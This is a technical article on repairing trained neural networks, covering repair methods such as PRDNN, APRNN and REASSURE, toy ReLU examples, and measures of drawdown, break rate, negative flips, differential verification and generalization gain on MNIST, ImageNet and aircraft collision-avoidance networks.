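# Drawdown, locality and generalization of repaired neural networks

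## Repairing a trained network: the problem, the methods and the test cases

Neural network repair means changing a trained network so that it gives correct outputs on inputs where it failed, without harming its performance on inputs it already handles well. It starts after testing or verification has found the failures.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It correctly classifies 96.5% of the test images, but only 20% of similar images with artificial fog added. Guessing among the ten digits would score about 10%.

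The obvious remedy, adding foggy digits to the training data and retraining, is often impractical. Training even a mid-sized image network can take days or weeks, the original data may be private or lost, and a retrained network can make new mistakes on inputs it used to handle correctly. Refaeli and Katz (2021) give much the same reasons in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*. Most repair methods therefore work from the trained network and a repair set, which consists of the inputs, or regions of inputs, that the repair is meant to fix. A repair set of a hundred foggy digits is typical in size.

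Sotoudeh and Thakur set four requirements for a repair. Efficacy means the repaired network is correct on everything in the repair set. Generalization means it is also correct on similar inputs, here foggy digits outside the hundred. Locality means it behaves as before on dissimilar inputs, such as clean digits. Efficiency means the repair can be computed in reasonable time on networks of realistic size. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the same requirements with individual images. Suppose the network mistakes a foggy "7" for a "5". Fixing that image should also help with a foggy "9" the network mistakes for an "8", and it should not break a "2" the network already gets right.

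Generalization and locality conflict. A lookup table that stores the right answers for the hundred foggy images, and overrides the network on those exact images, has perfect efficacy and locality. It takes almost no time to build, but it does not help with any other foggy digit. A change broad enough to help with fog in general has to alter weights that the network also uses for clean digits. Researchers measure the damage as drawdown, the accuracy lost on inputs the repair should not affect, and the benefit as generalization gain, the accuracy gained on similar inputs outside the repair set.

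### Layers, weights and linear regions

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The repair literature mostly deals with the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive and "off" otherwise.

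Tao and colleagues use a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input x, a layer of three ReLU units and one output y:

- h₁ = ReLU(−x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x − 2)
- h₃ = ReLU(0.5x)
- y = 0.5h₁ − 0.5h₂ + h₃ − 0.5

The weights of the first layer are −1, 1 and 0.5. For x = 4 the three units give 0, 2 and 2, and the output is 0.5.

A linear region is a set of inputs that switch the same ReLU units on and off. The toy network has three. Below 0 only h₁ is on, and y = −0.5x − 0.5. Between 0 and 2 only h₃ is on, and y = 0.5x − 0.5. Above 2 both h₂ and h₃ are on, their slopes cancel, and y stays at 0.5. With more inputs the regions become polytopes, bodies with flat sides, but the whole network is still a linear function inside each region.

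The corners of a linear region determine the network's output everywhere inside it. The toy network outputs 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, but −0.5 at x = 0, where two regions meet. Checking only the two ends of that interval would miss the dip, but cutting the interval at 0 and checking the ends of each piece catches it. Sotoudeh and Thakur cite theoretical work suggesting that an n-dimensional region, in a network with m units, breaks into on the order of mⁿ pieces. Cutting up a five-dimensional box therefore takes much more computation than cutting up a line through the input space.

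A second difficulty, which shapes most of the methods below, is that a weight controls both the slope of a unit and the point where it switches on. If the weight into h₂ goes from 1 to 2, the unit's slope changes and its switching point moves from x = 2 to x = 1. The output on a fixed input can therefore change slope abruptly as a weight changes, which makes an exact search for the best weights hard even when only one layer may change.

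### Specifications, points and regions

A specification states which outputs are allowed for a given set of inputs. For a digit image, it might require the score for "7" to be at least as high as every other digit's score. One specification in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) requires an aircraft collision-avoidance network to advise "strong right" if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. "Near" and "from the left" become numerical limits on position and heading, so the specification applies to every situation inside a three-dimensional box.

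Pointwise repair corrects a network's outputs at finitely many individual inputs. In Tao and colleagues' example, the specification requires the toy network's output to lie between −0.1 and 0.1 at x = −1.5 and x = −0.5. Before repair, the outputs there are 0.25 and −0.25. The repair changes the weight into h₁ from −1 to −0.4 and the final bias from −0.5 to −0.2, which brings the outputs to 0.1 and −0.1.

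Region repair fixes every input in a continuous region, such as a box or polytope. For the toy network, the corresponding requirement is that the output stay between −0.1 and 0.1 for all x from −1.5 to −0.5. The same two changes happen to meet this requirement, because the interval lies inside one linear region both before and after the repair, and the repaired outputs at its two ends are within the bounds.

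In a more realistic example, Sotoudeh and Thakur draw a straight line, in the space of all images, from a clean digit to its foggy version. The points on the line are images of the same digit with different amounts of fog, and the specification requires the network to classify all of them correctly. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each input number. A single point is a box whose lower and upper limits are equal.

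### What "provable" covers

Several of these methods are called "provable repair". The proof concerns efficacy: if the method returns a repaired network, that network satisfies the specification on the repair set. In the toy repair, the proof covers inputs from −1.5 to −0.5. But the final bias feeds into every output, so the repair also raises y by 0.3 at every input from 0 upward, which the specification doesn't rule out. At x = 4, for example, the output goes from 0.5 to 0.8. Similarly, a proof about a hundred foggy digits doesn't establish how the network will handle other foggy digits or the clean ones, so that has to be measured.

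For a finite repair set, a proof of efficacy adds fairly little, since anyone can run the repaired network on all hundred images. It is worth much more for regions, where no finite number of tests is enough. If the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur finds no repair of the chosen layer, it establishes that none exists within their construction, whereas when gradient descent fails, the engineer cannot tell whether the task is impossible or the learning rate was wrong.

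Some theorems guarantee more than correctness on the repair set. Sotoudeh and Thakur also prove that no smaller change to the chosen layer would satisfy the specification, and they expect small changes to preserve old behavior. Fu and Li object that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to the change in outputs, since a single weight can affect the function everywhere. The toy example supports this objection, though it cannot show how large the effect is in real networks. Fu and Li prove that their own method leaves outputs unchanged in every linear region that does not touch the repaired one. This theorem guarantees locality, but it does not guarantee that the repair fixes similar failures in other regions.

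The proofs are also limited because they generally assume exact real numbers, while computers round when they run networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that for inputs extremely close to a specification's boundary, numerical details can decide whether an input counts as a violation. Smallest-change repairs tend to land on that boundary, as the toy outputs of exactly 0.1 and −0.1 do. Refaeli and Katz include a safety margin in their formulation. In their worked example, the correct class must beat the wrong one by at least 0.1.

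### The families of methods

Layer-LP repair finds the smallest change to a layer's weights by linear programming, a standard way to minimize a linear quantity under linear constraints. The difficulty is making the problem linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool, PRDNN, uses a frozen copy of the network to determine which units are on and edits a second copy that computes the values. Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, keeps a single ordinary network, adds constraints that hold the relevant units on or off, and may also adjust the biases of later layers.

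Patch repair leaves the original weights unchanged. REASSURE, Fu and Li's tool, finds the linear region around a faulty input and computes a linear correction for that region. A small additional network applies the correction inside the region, and its output falls to zero just outside.

Minimal modification methods search for the smallest weight change that repairs the network. They use a constraint solver or a verifier (a program that tries to prove a property for all inputs in a region) to decide whether a candidate change is enough. MDNN, which Goldberger and colleagues published in 2020, changes a single layer. Refaeli and Katz split the network into pieces and solve a single-layer problem in each, so several layers can change together.

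Fine-tuning continues ordinary training from the existing weights, using mainly the faulty inputs. Retraining uses the original data with the faulty inputs added. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) describes the simplest form of fine-tuning, a loop that takes gradient steps until the network's output for the faulty input is correct or the loop reaches its step limit.

Some methods repair a network with gradient steps and then use a verifier to prove the repair correct. ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, computes a small box of intermediate values that should lead to correct outputs, then adjusts the early layers so that the faulty inputs produce values closer to that box. A verifier checks the result over the whole input region. If the proof fails, the tool splits the region and repairs each part separately.

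A large group of heuristic methods outside these families uses gradients, activation values or causal models to locate suspicious units or weights, then modifies them. Six of the ten methods that Ma and colleagues compare are of this kind. They give no guarantee, and most need additional data.

### The test cases

Repair papers reuse the same few datasets and networks. Each MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the official test set contains 10,000 images. MNIST-C contains artificially corrupted copies of those test images, and the repair papers mostly use the foggy version. Each foggy digit has a clean original, which makes it easy to measure both gains on foggy images and losses on clean ones.

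ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a validation set of 50,000 images. Researchers pair it with two sources of failures, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. ImageNet-A, or the natural adversarial examples, contains 7,500 images that modern networks commonly misclassify. For example, SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, classifies a photograph of a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence. Sotoudeh and Thakur and Tao and colleagues do not measure generalization on these images because they have no feature in common. ImageNet-C applies algorithmic corruptions such as fog to the validation images at severities from 1 to 5, so a repair at one severity could plausibly carry over to another.

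ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) explains that engineers adopted neural networks for this family of systems because a network takes far less memory than the large lookup table it replaces. ACAS Xu has 45 networks. Each takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. Repair papers often use the network N₂,₉ because Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that it violates a stated safety property. The networks are small and old by current standards, but verification researchers still use them, and the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe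 included an ACAS Xu benchmark.

HCAS is a simplified relative of ACAS Xu. Its networks hold the two speeds constant and so need only three inputs. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), there are 40 networks, one for each combination of eight time values and five previous advisories. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports that the networks reduce the required storage from 40.6 MB to 442 KB and give the same advisory as the table they replace 97.9% of the time. Fu and Li had no separate test data for HCAS, so they measured accuracy on the training points. They chose HCAS over ACAS Xu because PRDNN, the main method they compared against, could not handle five-dimensional regions.

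The networks differ in size by a factor of tens of thousands, and results on the small ones do not necessarily hold for the large ones.

| Network | Input | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS N₁,₄ | 3 numbers | 5 advisories | about 3,000 |
| ACAS Xu N₂,₉ | 5 numbers | 5 advisories | 13,350 |
| MNIST 3 × 100 | 784 pixels | 10 digits | 89,610 |
| MNIST 9 × 100 | 784 pixels | 10 digits | 150,210 |
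| SqueezeNet, cut to nine classes | color photograph | 9 classes | 727,626 |
| AlexNet, cut to ten classes | color photograph | 10 classes | about 60 million |
| ResNet152 | color photograph | 1,000 classes | 60.2 million |
| VGG19 | color photograph | 1,000 classes | 143.7 million |

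## Measuring damage to behavior that should stay the same

Drawdown is the usual measure of what a repair costs. For an original network N, a repaired network N′ and a drawdown set S of test inputs,

drawdown = accuracy(N, S) − accuracy(N′, S)

Lower drawdown is better, and a negative value means that accuracy on S rose. Tao and colleagues, who state this definition formally, require S to share no inputs with the repair set and to represent what the network already does well. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the same subtraction but ask for inputs that are not similar to the repair set. Inputs that resemble the repaired ones but were already classified correctly can meet the first condition but not the second. One example is the fifth of foggy digits that the MNIST network classified correctly before any repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur put their foggy digits in the generalization set, where a much larger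 net gain in accuracy hides any digits that the network newly misclassifies.

### Origins of the term

Both groups cite *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017), a study of how networks lose earlier abilities when they train on something new. The researchers trained an ordinary network on five of the ten MNIST digits, then on each of the other five in turn. After each new digit, they tested the network on the first five and divided its accuracy by that of a network trained on all the data at once. The ratio averaged 0.06, although the network classified each new digit perfectly just after learning it. Fine-tuning on a handful of faulty inputs carries the same risk, because no other inputs contribute to the gradient steps.

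Repair researchers replaced the ratio with a difference, which some papers take as an absolute value and others leave signed. *Editable Neural Networks* defines drawdown as the mean absolute difference between test error before and after an edit, averaged over 1,000 separate edits to a classifier of small color photographs. Each edit forces the classifier to give one test image a randomly chosen, usually wrong, label. This definition counts improvements as damage. If one edit lowers accuracy by a point and another raises it by a point, the absolute version gives a drawdown of 1 and the signed version gives 0. *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications* (2023) keeps the absolute version. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the signed version and report a drawdown of −0.7 points for a cautious form of fine-tuning, which the absolute version would give as +0.7. Figures from the two versions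 are comparable only when every repair lowers accuracy.

Comparing repaired networks also requires their accuracy after repair, not just their drawdown. *Editable Neural Networks* proposes a training procedure that makes later edits less harmful. With a strong setting of that procedure, drawdown fell to 0.65 points, but the network's error before any edit was 7.19%. With a weaker setting, drawdown was 0.86 points and the initial error was 6.31%. Assuming that nearly every edit does some harm, adding drawdown to the initial error gives an error after an edit of about 7.8% for the strong setting and 7.2% for the weaker one. The strong setting therefore gives the worse network despite its lower drawdown.

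### Broken and fixed inputs

Drawdown measures the net loss of accuracy after a repair. Suppose a network classifies 9,650 of 10,000 test images correctly. If a repair makes it misclassify 300 of those but correctly classify 60 that it previously got wrong, the net loss is 240 images, a drawdown of 2.4 percentage points.

| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before repair | 9,350 | 300 | 9,650 |
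| Wrong before repair | 60 | 290 | 350 |
| Total | 9,410 | 590 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls from 96.5% to 94.1%, a drawdown of 2.4 points. The break rate, the share of inputs the old network got right that the repaired network gets wrong, is 300 out of 9,650, or 3.1%. The repair also corrects 60 other inputs, but that does little for a user who relied on the old network if the 300 new mistakes are the dangerous ones.

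Many different repairs would produce the same drawdown. One that broke 240 images and fixed none would have a break rate of 2.5%. At the other extreme, a repair that fixed all 350 original errors and broke 590 other images would have a break rate of 6.1%. In general, for an original accuracy a and a nonnegative drawdown d, the break rate lies between d/a and (d + 1 − a)/a. These bounds are useful because published results seldom include the counts. One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's MNIST repairs has exactly the accuracy and drawdown of the invented example, so we can infer only that its break rate is between 2.5% and 6.1%.

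Some repair researchers count broken inputs separately. *Arachne* (2019), which describes a search-based repair tool, reports average repair and break rates over 30 runs. Most of the work on this subject, however, concerns model updates, where a company replaces one trained model with another. This literature calls a broken input a "negative flip". *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the number of broken inputs divided by the total number of inputs, so it is slightly smaller than the break rate. In the example it is 3.0%.

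Their measurements show that a net accuracy figure can hide a lot of damage. Two ResNet-152 image classifiers, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If losses and gains are equal, replacing one with the other breaks about 5.2% of all images at a drawdown of zero. In another experiment, retraining a smaller network without special precautions raised its error rate only from 30.24% to 30.29% but broke 6.44% of the images. Even an upgrade from AlexNet to the far more accurate ResNet-152 broke about 3%. These figures give a rough estimate of how much damage full retraining does, though many engineers would regard it as the safe alternative to a repair. A repair that starts from the existing weights should break fewer inputs, but confirming this requires counting them.

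*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that negative flips also occur in text classifiers, even after slight changes to training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) is a recent attempt to reduce them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", in which an update makes the network lose its resistance to adversarial changes on particular inputs. An ordinary drawdown set would not detect these flips because it contains no adversarial inputs.

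A less accurate network can have more negative flips, so researchers also scale the count. Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the old and new networks' errors were independent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new network's error rate, which gives the share of the new network's errors that the update introduced.

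Label agreement, the share of inputs to which both networks give the same label, is a cruder measure but needs no correct labels. *Editable Neural Networks* measures locality by the complement, the share of predictions that change on a "control" set. Suppose that 40 of the 290 images that stay wrong in the example move from one wrong label to another. Then 400 labels change, and agreement is 96.0%. The 60 corrections also lower agreement, but the share of changed labels can never be smaller than the negative flip rate. An engineer without the original labels can therefore run both networks on unlabeled data to get an upper limit on the damage.

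| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Drawdown | (broken − fixed) / all inputs | 2.4 points |
| Break rate | broken / right before | 3.1% |
| Negative flip rate | broken / all inputs | 3.0% |
| Relative negative flip rate | negative flip rate / (accuracy before × error rate after) | 0.53 |
| Negative flip impact | broken / wrong after | 51% |
| Label agreement | same label before and after / all inputs | 96.0% |

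### Sampling error

A drawdown set is a sample, so its drawdown is an estimate. Both networks run on the same images and agree on most of them, so the right formula is the one for a paired difference. If b is the share of all inputs that break, f the share that the repair fixes, and n the number of inputs, then

standard error = √[(b + f − (b − f)²) / n]

With b = 0.030, f = 0.006 and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.19 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the drawdown runs from about 2.0 to 2.8 points. The formula for two separate samples would give 0.30 points, which is too large and could hide a real difference. The paired formula requires the counts of broken and fixed inputs, which is another reason to publish them.

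The standard error of drawdown is large when the drawdown set is small. Sotoudeh and Thakur test their SqueezeNet repairs on about 500 validation images and report a drawdown of 3.6 points after repairing 100 images. The standard error of that figure, calculated here, is at least 0.8 points, even if the repair did not accidentally correct any of the validation images. A drawdown of −0.4 points in the same experiment is a net gain of two images.

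The formula accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. A different set of faulty inputs would have produced a different repair with a different drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur's SqueezeNet drawdowns were 3.6, 1.1, 5.1 and 5.3 points for repair sets of 100, 200, 400 and 752 images. The dip at 200 probably reflects this variation between repairs, together with noise from the small test set. Measuring the variation requires repeated repairs, as in the 30 runs of *Arachne* or the 1,000 edits of *Editable Neural Networks*.

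### Changes in the outputs

Labels change only when one score overtakes another. To detect smaller changes, Fu and Li compute the norm difference, the average of ‖N(x) − N′(x)‖ over a set of inputs, using either the L∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single output, or the L₂ norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. They give maximum values of 1 for L∞ and √2 for L₂, which apply when the outputs are probabilities. *Editable Neural Networks* uses a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predicted probabilities, as a training penalty. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) notes that this penalty does not guarantee that the network's predictions stay the same.

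The norm difference can reveal a repair that has moved many outputs toward a decision boundary without pushing them across it, but it is a poor guide to how many decisions have changed. The toy repair described earlier raised the output by 0.3 at every input from 0 upward. If a controller acts on the sign of that output, its decision changes for inputs between 0.4 and 1, where the output goes from negative to positive. At all other inputs from 0 upward, the same shift leaves the decision unchanged.

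In Fu and Li's experiments, the repair with the smaller norm difference lost far more accuracy. When they used PRDNN to repair 20 linear regions of the HCAS network, the average L∞ difference on the training data was 0.0015, but accuracy on those data fell from 97.9% to 83.1%. When they retrained AlexNet with 20 faulty photographs added, the average difference on validation images was 0.43, nearly 300 times as large, but accuracy fell only from 83.1% to 82.9%. This is probably because the HCAS scores lie close together, so a tiny shift reorders them, while the photograph classifier has wide margins. Norm differences are therefore useful for comparing repairs of the same network but not very useful across networks, and they cannot replace a count of broken inputs.

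Fu and Li also report the norm difference near the repair, at points sampled around the faulty inputs or inside the area covered by the specification. They treat a smaller value as better, which is debatable because an input very close to a faulty one is often faulty too, and its output ought to change. A large difference near the repair may mean that the repair corrected the outputs there or that it damaged them, and telling which requires the correct labels.

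### Damage to regions and to safety properties

For networks with few inputs, one can count regions instead of points. The negative side effect, another of Fu and Li's measures, is the share of linear regions outside the repaired area that satisfied a specification before the repair and violate it afterward. A region counts as incorrect if the specification fails anywhere inside it, so the measure can include violations in areas so small that a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

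How much this measure covers depends on the specification. For the HCAS repair, Fu and Li looked for side effects in the mirror image of the repaired specification, where an aircraft approaches from the right and the network should advise "strong left". They found 79 correct regions there. When PRDNN repaired 20 faulty regions, 8% of these correct regions (about six) became incorrect. When it repaired all 87 faulty regions, none did, yet accuracy on the training data fell from 97.9% to 85.6%, so the damage must have been largely outside those 79 regions. The measure also gives a tiny region the same weight as a huge one. It takes extra work if the repair moves the boundaries between regions, because the old corners are then no longer the right points to check.

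Property drawdown is the share of previously safe points that the repair makes unsafe, where a point is "safe" if the network's output satisfies a stated safety property. Sotoudeh and Thakur measure this for ACAS Xu and call it drawdown. All 5,466 points in their drawdown set were correct before the repair, so no newly fixed points could offset the broken ones, and drawdown equals the break rate. Fine-tuning broke 650 points (11.9%), and PRDNN broke none.

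A property usually permits more than one output, and property drawdown is unaffected when a repair changes one permitted output to another. A repaired controller could satisfy "never advise a turn toward the other aircraft" at every test point while advising sharp turns where the old network correctly advised none. Property drawdown is valuable because safety properties describe the worst mistakes, but ordinary accuracy has to be checked too.

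### Choosing a drawdown set

The drawdown set should exclude repaired inputs. Their answers have changed from wrong to right, so they offset real losses. In a set of 10,000, 100 repaired inputs can hide a full percentage point of drawdown. This problem affects Fu and Li's MNIST comparison, where the faulty images came from the same test set used to measure accuracy. The drawdown set should also exclude inputs that a region repair covers but does not list individually. For example, if the repair set is a line from a clean digit to its foggy version, the clean digit is part of the repair set.

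For representative data, a simple random sample isn't enough. *Editable Neural Networks* reports that edits to a conventionally trained network do most of their damage to inputs of the same class as the edited one. In the invented example, suppose all 300 broken images are sevens, and the set contains about 1,000 sevens. The overall break rate would still be 3.1%, but the rate for sevens would be around 30%. Calculating break rates for each class, or for each advisory of a controller, reveals this without further testing.

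Damage on rare inputs should be measured on a separate sample. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 1,000 inputs, a random set of 10,000 contains about ten examples, and a repair that breaks all ten adds only 0.1 percentage points to the drawdown, well within sampling error. To detect such damage, the engineer can collect several hundred of these inputs and report their break rate separately. Mixing them into the main set would distort the average, unless the engineer weights each group by how often it occurs in use.

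Distance from the repair matters because different methods do harm in different places. Distant inputs can reveal harm from a change to shared weights, but detecting harm from a patch requires inputs near the repaired region. One way to obtain these is to alter repaired inputs by degrees, for example with lighter or heavier fog or another corruption, and keep the versions that the original network classified correctly. For a controller, the equivalent is to sample just outside the limits of the specified box. Results for near and distant inputs should be reported in separate columns, because an average would depend on the proportion of each.

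The difficulty of the data also affects the result. Kemker and colleagues found that networks usually retained more when learning variants of MNIST than variants of a bird-photograph or audio dataset. Their test is harsher than a repair, but it suggests that low drawdown on MNIST may not carry over to a harder task.

An engineer who uses a drawdown set to choose among repairs needs a second set to measure the chosen repair's drawdown. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired each of ten SqueezeNet layers in turn and reported the repair with the lowest drawdown. The lowest of ten noisy estimates tends to be too low, and with about 500 images the noise is large enough to matter.

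### What a clean sample proves

If a repair breaks nothing in the drawdown set, the usual standard error is zero, which understates the uncertainty. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the largest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n.

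For 5,466 inputs, the limit is about 0.055%, or one failure in roughly 1,800 inputs. At that rate, a controller that queried the network once a second could fail about twice an hour. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean inputs. A clean result on a set of 300 rare cases shows only that the failure rate among such cases is below about 1%.

The bound holds only for the distribution the inputs came from. Sotoudeh and Thakur took their ACAS Xu points from randomly chosen two-dimensional slices of a five-dimensional space, and real encounters may not resemble those slices. The bound also assumes independent draws. A thousand points from one slice may share the same few linear regions and so carry much less information than a thousand scattered over the whole space. The bound does not cover inputs chosen by an adversary, who would look for failures that random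 sampling is unlikely to find.

### Proving that the old and new networks agree

Within a bounded region a verifier can sometimes replace sampling altogether, by proving that the two networks agree on every input. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, distinguish two versions of the claim for a region X:

- ε-equivalence: ‖N(x) − N′(x)‖ stays within ε for every x in X.
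- Top-1 equivalence: N and N′ give the same class the highest score for every x in X.

ε-equivalence is the worst-case counterpart of the norm difference, and Top-1 equivalence amounts to label agreement of 100% over the whole region. Neither implies the other. Outputs that differ by less than ε can still change places at the top, as in the HCAS example, and a label can survive a large shift.

Differential verification bounds how much a repair changes a network's output by tracking the difference between the original and repaired networks layer by layer. This can give much tighter bounds than computing each network's output range separately and comparing the ranges. For inputs between 0 and 2, the toy network's output lies between −0.5 and 0.5 before the repair and between −0.2 and 0.8 afterward. From these ranges alone, the change could be anything from −0.7 to 1.3, but it is exactly 0.3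 at every point. Differential verification finds this value because the hidden units give identical values on this interval, so their difference is zero and only the change of 0.3 in the final bias remains.

*ReluDiff* (2020) is an early tool of this kind. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, writes every intermediate value as a constant plus a weighted sum of variables between −1 and 1. The two networks share the variables that describe the input, so common terms cancel when one network's values are subtracted from the other's. A unit that may be on for some inputs and off for others cannot be written exactly in this form, so VeryDiff adds an error term to cover both possibilities. If the accumulated error is too large for a proof, the tool splits the input region in half and tries each half separately.

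In Teuber and colleagues' own tests, VeryDiff proved ε-equivalence in 352 MNIST cases and 150 ACAS cases, compared with 175 and 121 for α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. VeryDiff also found 153 ACAS counterexamples, which are concrete inputs where the two networks' outputs differ by more than ε. An engineer checking a repair could add such inputs to the drawdown set. The second network in these tests came from pruning (removing weights), sometimes with further training. The results are encouraging for repairs that make similarly small changes, but they don't show that the method works on repaired networks.

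The approach has several limits. Both equivalence problems are coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Tracking differences may also help less when the weight changes are larger or when more units could be either on or off. The networks cannot be Top-1 equivalent on a region that contains an input whose label the repair corrected, so the engineer has to pick regions that the repair should have left alone. For image classifiers, these are usually small boxes around individual images, or regions where only a few pixels vary, so even a successful proof covers a tiny part of the input space. The prospects for wider coverage are much better for a controller with five inputs.

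For classifiers, Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences slowed down proofs of Top-1 equivalence. A large region contains inputs on which the original network's top two scores are nearly tied, and even a slight possible shift there defeats the proof. They therefore restrict the claim to inputs on which the original network's confidence is at least δ. The top score then leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 for a confidence of 90%. If the repair can reduce that lead by no more than 2, the label cannot change. VeryDiff certified this weaker property in 77 cases on networks that classify particle jets at CERN, while α,β-CROWN certified it in 18.

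For a repair, the restriction excludes the inputs most likely to break, which are those the original network classified correctly by a narrow margin. Sampling still has to cover these inputs. A proof that the two networks agree throughout a region shows that the repair broke nothing there, but both networks may make the same mistakes.

Differential verification in the style of VeryDiff works on two ReLU networks with the same number of layers, so it suits APRNN and fine-tuning. But PRDNN produces two linked copies of the network, which need a special encoding before this method can be used. For patch repair, a verifier is less necessary away from the repair, because Fu and Li's locality theorem already applies there.

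When the requirement is a safety property and the exact output does not matter, it is enough to run an ordinary verifier on the repaired network alone. If the verifier proves the property over a region, property drawdown there is zero, regardless of how the original network behaved.

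## Measuring whether a repair fixes similar failures it was not given

Generalization gain reverses the subtraction used for drawdown and applies it to a different test set. For a set S of inputs that resemble the repair set but are not in it,

generalization gain = accuracy(N′, S) − accuracy(N, S)

Higher values of this measure are better. Sotoudeh and Thakur called it "generalization efficacy" in 2021, and Tao and colleagues later shortened the name to "generalization". In one of the 2021 experiments, repairing the last layer of an MNIST network on 100 lines from clean digits to their foggy versions raised accuracy on the foggy test images from 19.5% to 65.5%, a gain of 46 points.

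### What counts as similar

The definition leaves the choice of S to the tester, and repair researchers have made quite different choices. For example, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) repair networks that contain a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger such as a small white square in the corner of an image. An attacker plants the trigger in the training data so that the network gives the attacker's label to any image carrying it. The paper's generalization set consists of other images with the same trigger.

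| Repair set | Generalization set | Accuracy on it before repair | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 foggy digits | 9,000 other foggy digits | under 20% | Tao and colleagues |
| 50 photographs with fog of severity 3 | the same photographs at severities 1, 2, 4 and 5 | not reported | Tao and colleagues |
| 50 images with a backdoor trigger | thousands of other images with that trigger | 0.5% to 12.4% | Ma and colleagues |
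| aircraft encounters that violate a safety rule | other encounters that violate the same rule | 0% | Sotoudeh and Thakur; Tao and colleagues |

A gain on other foggy digits is evidence that the repair helps with fog in general. The test on foggy photographs supports a much narrower claim. APRNN's repairs raised accuracy there by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 points for VGG19, or 38 and 46 of the 200 test images. Each of the 200 shows a photograph that the repair had already corrected at another severity, so it would take a separate test on other photographs to show whether the network now handles unseen foggy photographs better. Gains in different rows of the table therefore measure different things, and ranking tools across rows makes little sense.

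Testers also have to decide whether S should hold every input of the chosen kind or only the failures. The foggy sets hold every input, so a gain measured on them already subtracts any digits the repair breaks. The aircraft sets hold only violations, so a repair can't break anything in them, and any damage it does can only appear in the drawdown set.

The 2021 and 2023 experiments have no generalization set for the natural adversarial examples, because these images have no common feature for a repair to generalize from. Foggy digits all contain fog, but the fox squirrel mistaken for a sea lion and a dragonfly that another network takes for a manhole cover are alike only in being misclassified. A tester could still set aside some of the images and measure accuracy on them, but a gain of zero would be hard to interpret. It might mean that the repair was too narrow or that there was nothing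 to generalize.

One of Sotoudeh and Thakur's baselines, a cautious form of fine-tuning, gives a rough idea of what such a test would find. It holds back a quarter of the repair set and stops training when accuracy on the held-back images starts to fall. On the natural adversarial examples, it stopped with at most 28% of the repair set correct, compared with about 18% before training. Training on some of these images apparently did little to improve accuracy on the others. This fits the researchers' reason for leaving the test out, but the evidence is weak because the held-back quarter of a 100-image repair set is only 25 images, and the fine-tuning also penalized large weight changes.

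### A lookup table as the null case

The lookup table described earlier is a useful baseline. Tao and colleagues built one and ran it alongside the repair tools on three MNIST networks. As expected, it had perfect efficacy, no drawdown and no generalization gain. Running it on 10,000 images took 0.26 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds for the network alone.

The table of stored answers beats nearly every other method when ranked only by efficacy and drawdown. On the smallest of the three networks, APRNN's repair had a drawdown of 1.28 points and a generalization gain of 31.53 points. Without the generalization figure, an engineer would have to prefer the table. Low drawdown is an achievement only if the repair also generalizes or the engineer needs to fix only the listed inputs. For example, an operator who needs one particular stop sign classified correctly may be satisfied with a stored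 answer.

A table cannot list the infinitely many inputs in a region, so Tao and colleagues wrote a lookup function for region repair. The function uses linear programming to check whether each input lies inside one of the repaired polytopes and, if so, returns the required class. Like the table, it has perfect efficacy and zero gain, but the check slows the network down considerably.

A lookup table can also show whether the generalization set is properly separated from the repaired inputs. If it is, the table's gain on that set must be zero, so any positive gain means that the set contains repaired inputs.

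### Rotated foggy eights

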